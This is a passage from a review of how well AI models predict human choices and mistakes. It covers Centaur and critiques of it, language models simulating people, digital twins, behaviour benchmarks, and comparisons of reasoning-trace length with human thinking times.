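A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of 64%, and 0.56 is equivalent to 57%. Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

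The new story was a version of the two-step task. In the usual version, the player picks one of two spaceships, which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version but not on the new one, in which the player travels by magic carpet. The new structure was a game with three options, whereas the closest games in training had two. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test.

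The task-specific models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Binz and colleagues gave each of them a single set of parameters for all participants, while psychologists normally fit such models to each person. Centaur could adjust to individuals by reading their earlier choices. In the three-option game, the rival model had to use parameters fitted to a two-option game. Its score of 0.98 is little better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options, so its parameters transferred badly, but a version fitted to the new game might have done much better.

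Centaur also reproduced a well-known departure from the best strategy in the two-step task. Suppose a spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. A player who considers where the ships usually go should switch to the other ship, which is more likely to go there. Many people instead choose the same ship again because it was followed by a reward. Some people nearly always reason about the destinations, some nearly always repeat what was rewarded, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game on its own, its simulated players showed a similar range.

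### The task or the earlier choices?

In The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called Centaur the first model to do all these kinds of tasks just like a human subject. Other researchers suspected that it did well for reasons that had little to do with the tasks.

People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Centaur can use all of a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested how much it relied on such patterns by separating the task description from the choice history. Centaur still beat the task-specific models in some tasks when given no task description, but in others it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing.

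Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened on each trial.
- They removed everything except the choices.
- They replaced the instructions with a command to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

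With no instructions or with the misleading command, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the task-specific models in all four tasks. Given only the choices, it beat those models in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. They also report that in every task it predicted people best with the original text, so it did make some use of the description.

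The third test is weak evidence because the participants in the record had never received the command to choose J, and their choices did not follow it. A good predictor should give more weight to what a participant has been doing than to an instruction the participant is evidently ignoring. The result shows that Centaur does not obey commands, but its training had rewarded it only for predicting choices. The test with only choices is more informative, because in two tasks the pattern of responses alone was enough to beat models that had information about the task.

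In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme but enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions about the study before it published the article.

### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can predict each choice well from the ones before it and still behave quite unlike a person when it plays on its own. Suppose a player chooses one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses a second machine 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it would never change machines if it played by the same rule.

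Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on predicting choices and on making its own. In one game, the better of two options paid off 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play was more like the learner's.

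The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test allowed a more direct comparison of errors. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule (perseveration) and sometimes abandon the right one for no good reason. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made far more errors of both kinds than people did. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices and reproduced their errors better than Centaur did.

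The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about the horizon task, in which players choose between two slot machines and know how many choices they have left. People explore the less familiar machine more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of choices left. Both could be right if Centaur explores about as much as people overall but doesn't explore more when it has more choices left.

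Centaur is still useful for predicting a person's next mistake from a record of earlier ones. It is less reliable for predicting mistakes in an experiment that nobody has run, because it then has to base each prediction on its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

### A model without human limits

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. They report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's results in the team's tests of short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

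The memory result follows from how Centaur works. People can usually repeat about seven digits because their short-term memory is small and fades. Centaur has access to the whole transcript at every step, so nothing in its design makes it forget a digit. It can learn from records of memory experiments that people forget, but this may not carry over to a test that looks different. In ACT-R, the cognitive architecture from the previous section, forgetting comes from a mechanism that works the same way in every task.

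Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Not Even Wrong*. ACT-R could not reproduce data in which memories became easier to recall as time passed or in which people remembered long lists better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict such data as readily as it did real people's behaviour, so its success excludes few accounts of how the mind works. They also point out that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, and the original participants may have seen pictures or had limited time to respond.

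People take longer over choices when they are less certain, a regularity known as Hick's law, so Centaur's predictions about choices can be used indirectly to predict reaction times. Binz and colleagues used the spread of Centaur's predicted probabilities as a measure of uncertainty and accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77% for the task-specific models. The 87% includes differences between participants that the statistical method estimated separately.

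Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the spread is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to predict choices. The result therefore follows from predicting choices well and contains no information about how long any mental step takes. Centaur's own computing time depends on the hardware.

### Trying to match Centaur without its training

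Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model a file describing trials of the two-step task and compared its answers with 300 human decisions. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. The published scores on the task were 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the task-specific model.

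The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, while Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities. More seriously, the file listed which choices would lead to treasure on the current trial, which the human players could not know. When the researchers removed this information, the scores rose to 0.67 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.69 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. Nearly all of the models' success therefore came from this information, and the experiment does not show that an ordinary language model can predict people as Centaur does.

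Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. In their second comparison, Da Pelo and colleagues showed language models an example of typical activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce figures for each decision. Three models' figures had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with the real scans. The researchers acknowledge that part of this agreement may come from reproducing the general pattern in the example, not from predicting how activity changed between trials. The two studies measured different things, so the second result does not refute the first, but it suggests that a high correlation with brain activity is weak evidence on its own.

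Da Pelo and colleagues' main argument, which does not depend on either experiment, is that very different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so Centaur's success cannot show that it works as people do. They list four components that theories of human learning require for the two-step task and find only one in Centaur, the ability to retain information between the first choice and the result. They count learning during the task among the missing components because Centaur's parameters stay fixed. But its predictions change as it processes more trials, so whether it learns depends partly on how learning is defined.

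### The reply: an imperfect simulator can still suggest theories

In September 2026, three of Centaur's authors addressed some of these criticisms in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, written with Younes Strittmatter, a co-author of the critique by Namazova and colleagues (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). They accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still help researchers find theories because it only has to be right about the patterns that distinguish one theory from another.

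They tested this with an automated system in which language models design experiments, compare two theories and rewrite the one that fits the results worse. Centaur replaced the human participants, and in each experiment it chose between two products with up to five ratings each, some more reliable than others. The system started from two classic theories. In Take-The-Best, people compare the products one rating at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decide based on the first rating that differs. In Tallying, they choose the product that wins on more ratings.

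After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing a product were off by about 14 percentage points on a typical question, compared with 33 for Take-The-Best and 40 for Tallying. Theories that the same system had developed from human data were off by about 13, but they had an advantage because that data came from the same ten experiments.

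Take-The-Best and Tallying were weak competitors because both ignore the size of the difference between two ratings. The task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses, since it was close to an experiment in Psych-101, gave participants no feedback, and had no trials that depended on earlier ones. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when an experiment moves away from Centaur's training data or when the competing theories make similar predictions. Their result shows that theories found with Centaur can also apply to people, at least for tasks like this one, but it does not resolve the objection that Centaur lacks human limits.

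### Turning predictors into readable theories

Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur to improve a theory of a simpler version of the product task, in which four experts of differing reliability approve or reject each of two products. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people count the approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat the formula's by the widest margin. In all ten, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert.

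They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts approvals, and the second gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two least reliable approve of product B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2, while the second score gives A 1 and B 0.375. A person who gives the second score more than about 62% of the weight in the average will prefer A.

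On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, the original formula scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7. The weighted average, with two adjustable numbers per person, had matched Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers had revised their formula after seeing where it failed on the same data, so its score is probably somewhat optimistic. But they found a regularity in the ten choices that they could state in a sentence and test on new people.

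Another approach is to make the network small enough to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks that carry only one to four numbers from each trial to the next. In six tasks where people or animals learned from rewards, these networks often predicted individual choices better than classical models and as well as much larger networks. Because there were so few numbers, the researchers could work out the learning rule each network had learned by plotting how the numbers changed after every choice and reward. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) instead had a language model write short programs and repeatedly revise the ones that predicted best. For each of three species, the programs predicted behavior in a reward-learning task better than the best existing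 models.

Researchers can use a readable model to see what kind of mistake to expect and when. For example, if the model's number for an option's value barely changes after a disappointing result, the model will predict that the person keeps choosing the option after it has stopped paying. Researchers can then look for that mistake in a new experiment, which is much harder with a prediction from a model as large as Centaur.

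A readable model can predict people's choices without following the steps people take. In the best theory that Jagadish and colleagues found using Centaur, people compare ratings in order of reliability and stop early if one difference is large enough. In one of the theories found using human data, people add up all the ratings, with diminishing returns. The two theories predict people's choices about equally well. If both predict the same mistake, then under the first theory the person made it because they never looked at some ratings, and under the second because they gave too little weight to ratings they saw. An experiment that hid each rating until the participant clicked on it, as the spider's-web task did with its rewards, could help show which theory is right.

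## Language models asked to act as people: do they make people's mistakes?

Centaur learned to predict people from millions of recorded choices. Most researchers who use a language model in place of people skip that training. They give an ordinary model a description of a person and a question from an experiment, then treat the reply as that person's answer. The description can range from a name to the transcript of a two-hour interview.

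A simulation can match a group's average answer without reproducing the spread of its answers or its mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If half of a group gives each answer, a simulation in which everyone says 7.5 cents matches the group's average, but its answers don't vary and nobody in it makes the human mistake. If half the simulated people say 5 cents and half say 10, the simulation also matches the spread and the mistake, but it may still give the mistake to the wrong people.

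### Answers too accurate to be human

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had language models complete the written record of an experiment. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The prompt described an offer to a named person, such as Ms. Huang, and stopped just before her decision. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject", and repeated this with 10,000 pairs of names.

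A player who only wants money should accept any offer above zero, but people usually turn down very low ones. The most capable model in this test also usually turned down very low offers, while smaller models accepted small and large offers at about the same rate.

The simulated people were much less human when they estimated quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Most of those simulated by the three newest models, which included GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer, an effect Aher and colleagues call hyper-accuracy distortion. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. The child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and converted the result into 166 days. Earlier models didn't have this problem, so the researchers suspected that it came from training models to be more truthful.

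*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) found a similar change from older to newer models. GPT-3 made much the same errors as people on puzzles like the bat and ball, and on questions with a false detail that people tend to miss, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided these errors. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), the older models made them even though they could do the arithmetic. ChatGPT usually got the puzzles right even when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, perhaps because it had seen many similar puzzles in training.

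### Expecting people to choose sensibly

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on the 9,831 choices between gambles that Peterson and colleagues had analysed. The models predicted which gamble a person would choose. All except Claude 3 Opus also estimated the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and chose for themselves as if they were participants. The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

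The table shows correlations for the first task, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with choosing the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with choosing the higher expected value. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and models, because the rational rule and the models' reasoned answers each select one gamble per problem, whereas the human figure is the share of people who chose it. That share varies between problems, so its correlation with the rule would be below 1 even if most people chose the better gamble in every problem.

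When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, the correlation between its answers and expected value fell to 0.41, but it predicted people's choices no better. Its errors were different from theirs. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to its answers, and the best-fitting one suggested that it usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them altogether, whereas people distort them.

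The prompts may have contributed to the result, because they told the model that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to telling it to make a goal-based prediction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what a monkey would choose, its answers had a correlation of 0.63 with real people's choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when they asked about men and women of various ages. So GPT-4o could predict less rational choices, but it didn't do so when the prompt described a human.

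A goal-based predictor makes the same kind of error, because it overestimates how good people are at getting what they want. This amounts to setting β too high in the noisy-rational formula, although lowering β could not make the worse gamble the more likely choice.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between bags of candy by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are rational. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's. This correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks, which are harder to reason about.

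Language models therefore seem to judge people much as people judge each other. This could explain why simulated people are convincing, because an observer who also expects sensible choices won't notice that the mistakes are missing. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how much risk sways others, but they did not ask people to predict choices in the same gambles.

More capable models do not necessarily answer more like people. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of the payoffs from games were closer to game theory than those of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but further from people's. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used a task in which participants first gather evidence and then draw a conclusion. People and reasoning models did about equally well overall but made different mistakes. People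 gathered evidence almost optimally but lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when drawing conclusions. The models lost 5.1 points through poor choices of evidence, then drew almost optimal conclusions from what they had gathered.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model with detailed information about one real person in its prompt. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people.

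| What the prompt says about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers would have an accuracy of 0.629. The extra questions made the twins somewhat better at ranking people but barely better at predicting each person's answer. The twins' average answer on an outcome was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, roughly the error expected from surveying ten people.

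Peng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The study also reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across the questions each person answered. A simulation can score well on that measure by predicting agreement with statements that nearly everyone agrees with. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, so a simulation has to predict how one person differs from another to score well.

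Limited information, rather than the language model, probably explains some of the weakness. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. But *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that people given long records of users' online behaviour predicted those users' actions substantially better than language models given the same records. At least in that setting, the models failed to use some of the information in the records.

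The twins also made too few mistakes. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training data probably included the famous experiment's published result. A simulation that reproduces a well-known bias may therefore be repeating published findings, so new experiments are the better test.

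### Broad benchmarks

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets and tested how well 45 models could predict the shares of a group giving each answer. In simplified form, the score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of an even split from people)

where distance is half the sum of the differences in shares. If people split 70% to 30% and a model predicts 90% to 10%, both distances are 0.2 and the score is zero. The model has the right favourite but is no closer to the real shares than an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. They did better on opinion surveys than on gambles and moral dilemmas. Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

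*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and personality questionnaires. For the six leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of predictions was 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the narrowest spread of the six. Centaur reproduced 93% of the human spread but ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals.

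One of the games rewards predicting the limits of other people's reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all pick 0. Real players pick higher numbers, so winning depends on judging how far ahead the others think. GPT-4.1 won 17% of its games against recorded human players, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. But GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95% of economics contest questions correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 did well at both, with 16% and 95%, so knowing more economics does not have to make a model worse at predicting people.

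Several researchers warn against replacing human subjects because of results like these. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using them in economics, notes that a study without human subjects gives the right result only if the simulation reproduces people's answers without error. It recommends collecting some human answers and supplementing them with simulated ones. Peng and colleagues also caution against using digital twins too early.

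### Describing how people reason

Most of these prompts describe who a person is, but *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) used prompts that describe how people reason. It began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20, with a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A player who ignores the bonus asks for 20, one who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, and one who thinks a step further asks for 18.

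Manning and Horton wrote prompts for different depths of this reasoning and found the mixture that made GPT-4o best match the choices of fewer than 200 people. They also fitted mixtures of other prompts, which used historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people in one version of the game but failed in others. For instance, an instruction to pick 18 can't be followed when the choices run from 1 to 10. In four new games, the mixture of reasoning depths predicted people's choices with 53% to 73% less error than GPT-4o with no added instructions.

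For a larger test, they defined 883,320 variations on the game, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the mixture gave the actions people took 3.41 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, and 2.44 times the probability that game theory's solution for rational players did. Plain GPT-4o may be a weak baseline, since any mixture of prompts produces more varied play. But variety alone can't explain the gain, because the mixtures of historical figures and personality types were also varied and did not generalize to other versions of the game.

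The prompts work as a process model written in English, whose steps the language model adapts to each new game. The researchers still had to know which kind of limit on the players' reasoning mattered. A mixture of reasoning depths does not account for a player who misreads the rules, and it predicts how common each choice will be but not which player will make it.

### Predicting stance and feelings

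In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer a user's state of mind before writing a reply as that user. During training, the model describes the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions or way of communicating. A second language model scores how well the description fits what the user wrote, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. The model is also rewarded for complete replies that make the same points as the user's.

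HumanLM's replies scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real ones in a set of comments, reviews, emails and chats from 26,000 people. A model trained to imitate the users' text scored 6.5, down from 9.5 before training. It had picked up the users' tone but often took the opposite side. The best alternative, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only its replies, scored 10.4. In a separate study, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41% of cases, against 31% and 28% for the other two models.

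These gains are not in predicting mistakes. Most of the posts have no correct answer, and a reply scores well if it makes the same points as the user, whether or not they are true. HumanLM's descriptions include the user's beliefs, so it might help predict mistakes that come from a false belief, but it has no category for a reasoning step the user left out.

Reasons generated by a language model can also make predictions worse. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) predicted people's interest in products from the reasons they gave. Replacing those reasons with generated ones often reduced accuracy. For example, one person doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough, but a language model might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy.

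### Why the mistakes go missing

If training models to be correct and helpful removes human errors, a base model, which has only learned to continue text, should behave more like people than the assistant made from it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found this difference in every model family it tested. It was greatest in reasoning and language processing, and larger in newer models.

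SimBench found more mixed results. Across 13 pairs of models, turning a base model into an assistant improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. However, Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to state what percentage of people would give each answer, which a model can do well without making people's mistakes itself.

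This later training can't be the whole explanation, because base models are also too accurate. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), these models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. One possible reason, Liu and colleagues suggest, is that writers and editors remove mistakes from text before a model learns from it.

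A second explanation is that prompts describe who a person is without describing how they reason. This would explain why supplying more than 500 of a person's answers hardly improved the accuracy of digital twins. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026), descriptions giving only age and gender even led to better predictions than detailed customer profiles. Manning and Horton's descriptions of reasoning, however, did improve predictions in new games. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) restricts what the simulated reader can remember of a text, instead of asking the model to pretend.

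It is difficult for a language model to play someone who knows less than it does, even when it can tell what that person doesn't know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most open-weight models could correctly identify what a character had heard, yet in most replies they used information the character could not have. Models playing pupils also reveal knowledge the pupils should lack, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls competence leakage. Most of the proprietary models in the role-playing study kept to what the character knew, so the problem is not inherent in language models.

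The third possible explanation is averaging over people. This would produce accurate averages with too little spread, as Claude Opus 5 did, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. But, as in chess, averaging cancels only the mistakes that differ from person to person, not those that most people share, so it can't explain why the twins lacked the attraction effect or why predictions follow expected value in problems where most people do not. An average of people's guesses also would not land exactly on the melting point of aluminium.

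Training a language model on human behaviour restores the variety of people's answers more easily than it identifies who will make which mistake. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), training on people's written answers brought the length and variety of a model's answers closer to theirs than describing an ordinary person in the prompt did. Huang and colleagues trained two models on 649,394 records of human behaviour. The models' predictions of how answers are distributed across a group improved by 46% and 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%.

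## Thinking times and intermediate steps as evidence of how a prediction is made

A language model may give the same answers as people without reaching them in the same way. Two theories of product choice from Jagadish and colleagues' system are about equally accurate, but only the one in which people stop at the first large difference gives a reason to expect quicker answers when the most reliable ratings are far apart. Response times could therefore distinguish between theories that predict choices about equally well. So could a record of the steps before a choice, such as the clicks in the spider's-web task.

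### One process for errors and times

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, predicts errors and response times together. It applies to quick decisions between two options. Evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random, with an average drift of v per second towards the right answer. If it reaches a boundary at +a, the person gives the right answer, and if it reaches −a, the wrong one. With a standard amount of noise,

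P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · (1 − 2 · P(error))

Harder problems have a lower drift. People can lower the boundary when they want to answer sooner.

| Situation | Drift v | Boundary a | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, careful person | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 s |
| Easy problem, hasty person | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s |
| Hard problem, careful person | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 s |

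Halving the boundary cuts the decision time by more than two-thirds and more than doubles the error rate. Halving the drift raises the error rate by the same amount but makes decisions slower. An observer can therefore use decision times to tell whether errors come from haste (a lower boundary) or difficulty (a lower drift), which is impossible from the answers alone.

If the drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options, the first formula is the noisy-rational formula, and the height of the boundary helps set β. The two models then predict identical choices, but only the drift-diffusion model predicts how long each choice takes. The drift-diffusion model has the same limitation as the noisy-rational model. To predict a mistake that most people make, the modeller must already know that the evidence will drift towards the wrong answer.

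### When chess players stop to think

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longer when thinking is more useful. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million Lichess games with 11 time limits. They measured the benefit of thinking by how much a deep Stockfish search raises the chance of winning compared with the program's depth-1 choice, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues did for two chess positions.

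At every time limit, players thought longer when the benefit of doing so was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger for better players, and the correlations within a game were low, roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Depth-1 Stockfish might resemble the first impressions of strong players more than those of weak ones, which would bias the comparison. However, the effect of skill remained when a model trained to imitate lower-rated players replaced Stockfish.

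Because the measured benefit of thinking relies on hindsight, Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit explained the players' thinking times better than the measured benefit did. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when the move that looked best at first was in fact the best.

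The researchers then used game results to measure how much a player's chances fall as the clock runs down, and calculated how long each move is worth thinking about. The calculated times followed the same general pattern as the human times, with one clear exception. They implied that players should speed up as their time runs out, but real players were slowest in the middle of the game and faster at both ends, perhaps because they had decided on their opening moves beforehand. Russek and colleagues do not claim that players calculate these quantities. Their evidence shows that people tend to think when it is worthwhile, but it does not show what steps they take when they think.

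### Reasoning models and human solution times

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called a trace, before it answers. Researchers measure the trace's length in tokens, the short pieces of text the model produces one at a time, rather than in seconds, because the time taken depends on the hardware.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with the time people spent on seven kinds of problem. Both were shortest for arithmetic and longest for ARC, MIT News reported. In ARC, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

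Three studies extended the comparison. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models on six of the tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested 120 people and seven reasoning models on choosing which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a short story. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the original data, including the ARC puzzles.

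| Problems | Models | Correlation of trace length with human time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 on average |
| Six kinds, without ARC | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.24 to 0.87 |
| Six kinds, without ARC | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.27 to 0.91 |
| ARC puzzles | Five reasoning models | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Explaining a story | Seven reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 |

These correlations are across problems of the same kind. The correlation between the averages for each kind of problem was much higher, at 0.97 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 0.89 for the OpenAI models, but these figures were calculated from only seven and six averages respectively. The rows are also not strictly comparable. Arthur, for example, controlled for the number of words in each problem, which alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human times.

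### Whether difficulty alone explains the match

If two systems both do more work on harder problems, the amounts of work they do will correlate somewhat, even if they solve the problems differently. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary language models, when asked to reason step by step, lengthen their output on harder mathematics questions by about the same proportion as reasoning models do. In Arthur's experiment, the correlation with human times was 0.20 for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 and 0.33 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difference that could be due to chance.

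Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, suggest that the models' training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the models reproduce those lengths. Results from *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) count against this. Models trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces had an average correlation with human times of 0.34, down from 0.53 before the training and below DeepSeek-R1's own 0.64. If imitating long solutions were enough to produce the correlation, the trained models should have kept more of it.

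Arthur chose stories because their form doesn't show how hard they are. In a logic puzzle, a model might recognise a difficult type of argument and write more without reasoning more. Using stories rules out that shortcut, but difficulty could still be the common cause, because a story can also be hard when both explanations are almost equally plausible, and any competent system might respond to that.

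Hu and Wang found a more specific resemblance in arithmetic. Having to carry a digit reliably slowed people down when the sum was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger OpenAI model's traces showed the same pattern. But Vankov and colleagues found that this model wrote about as much for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones in a set of 12 problems, although people took longer over the double-digit sums.

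Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzles, which holds difficulty constant. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. The simple drift-diffusion model above predicts neither difference, because in it right and wrong answers to the same problem take equally long on average. Puzzles that took people longer did tend, to some extent, to have longer model traces.

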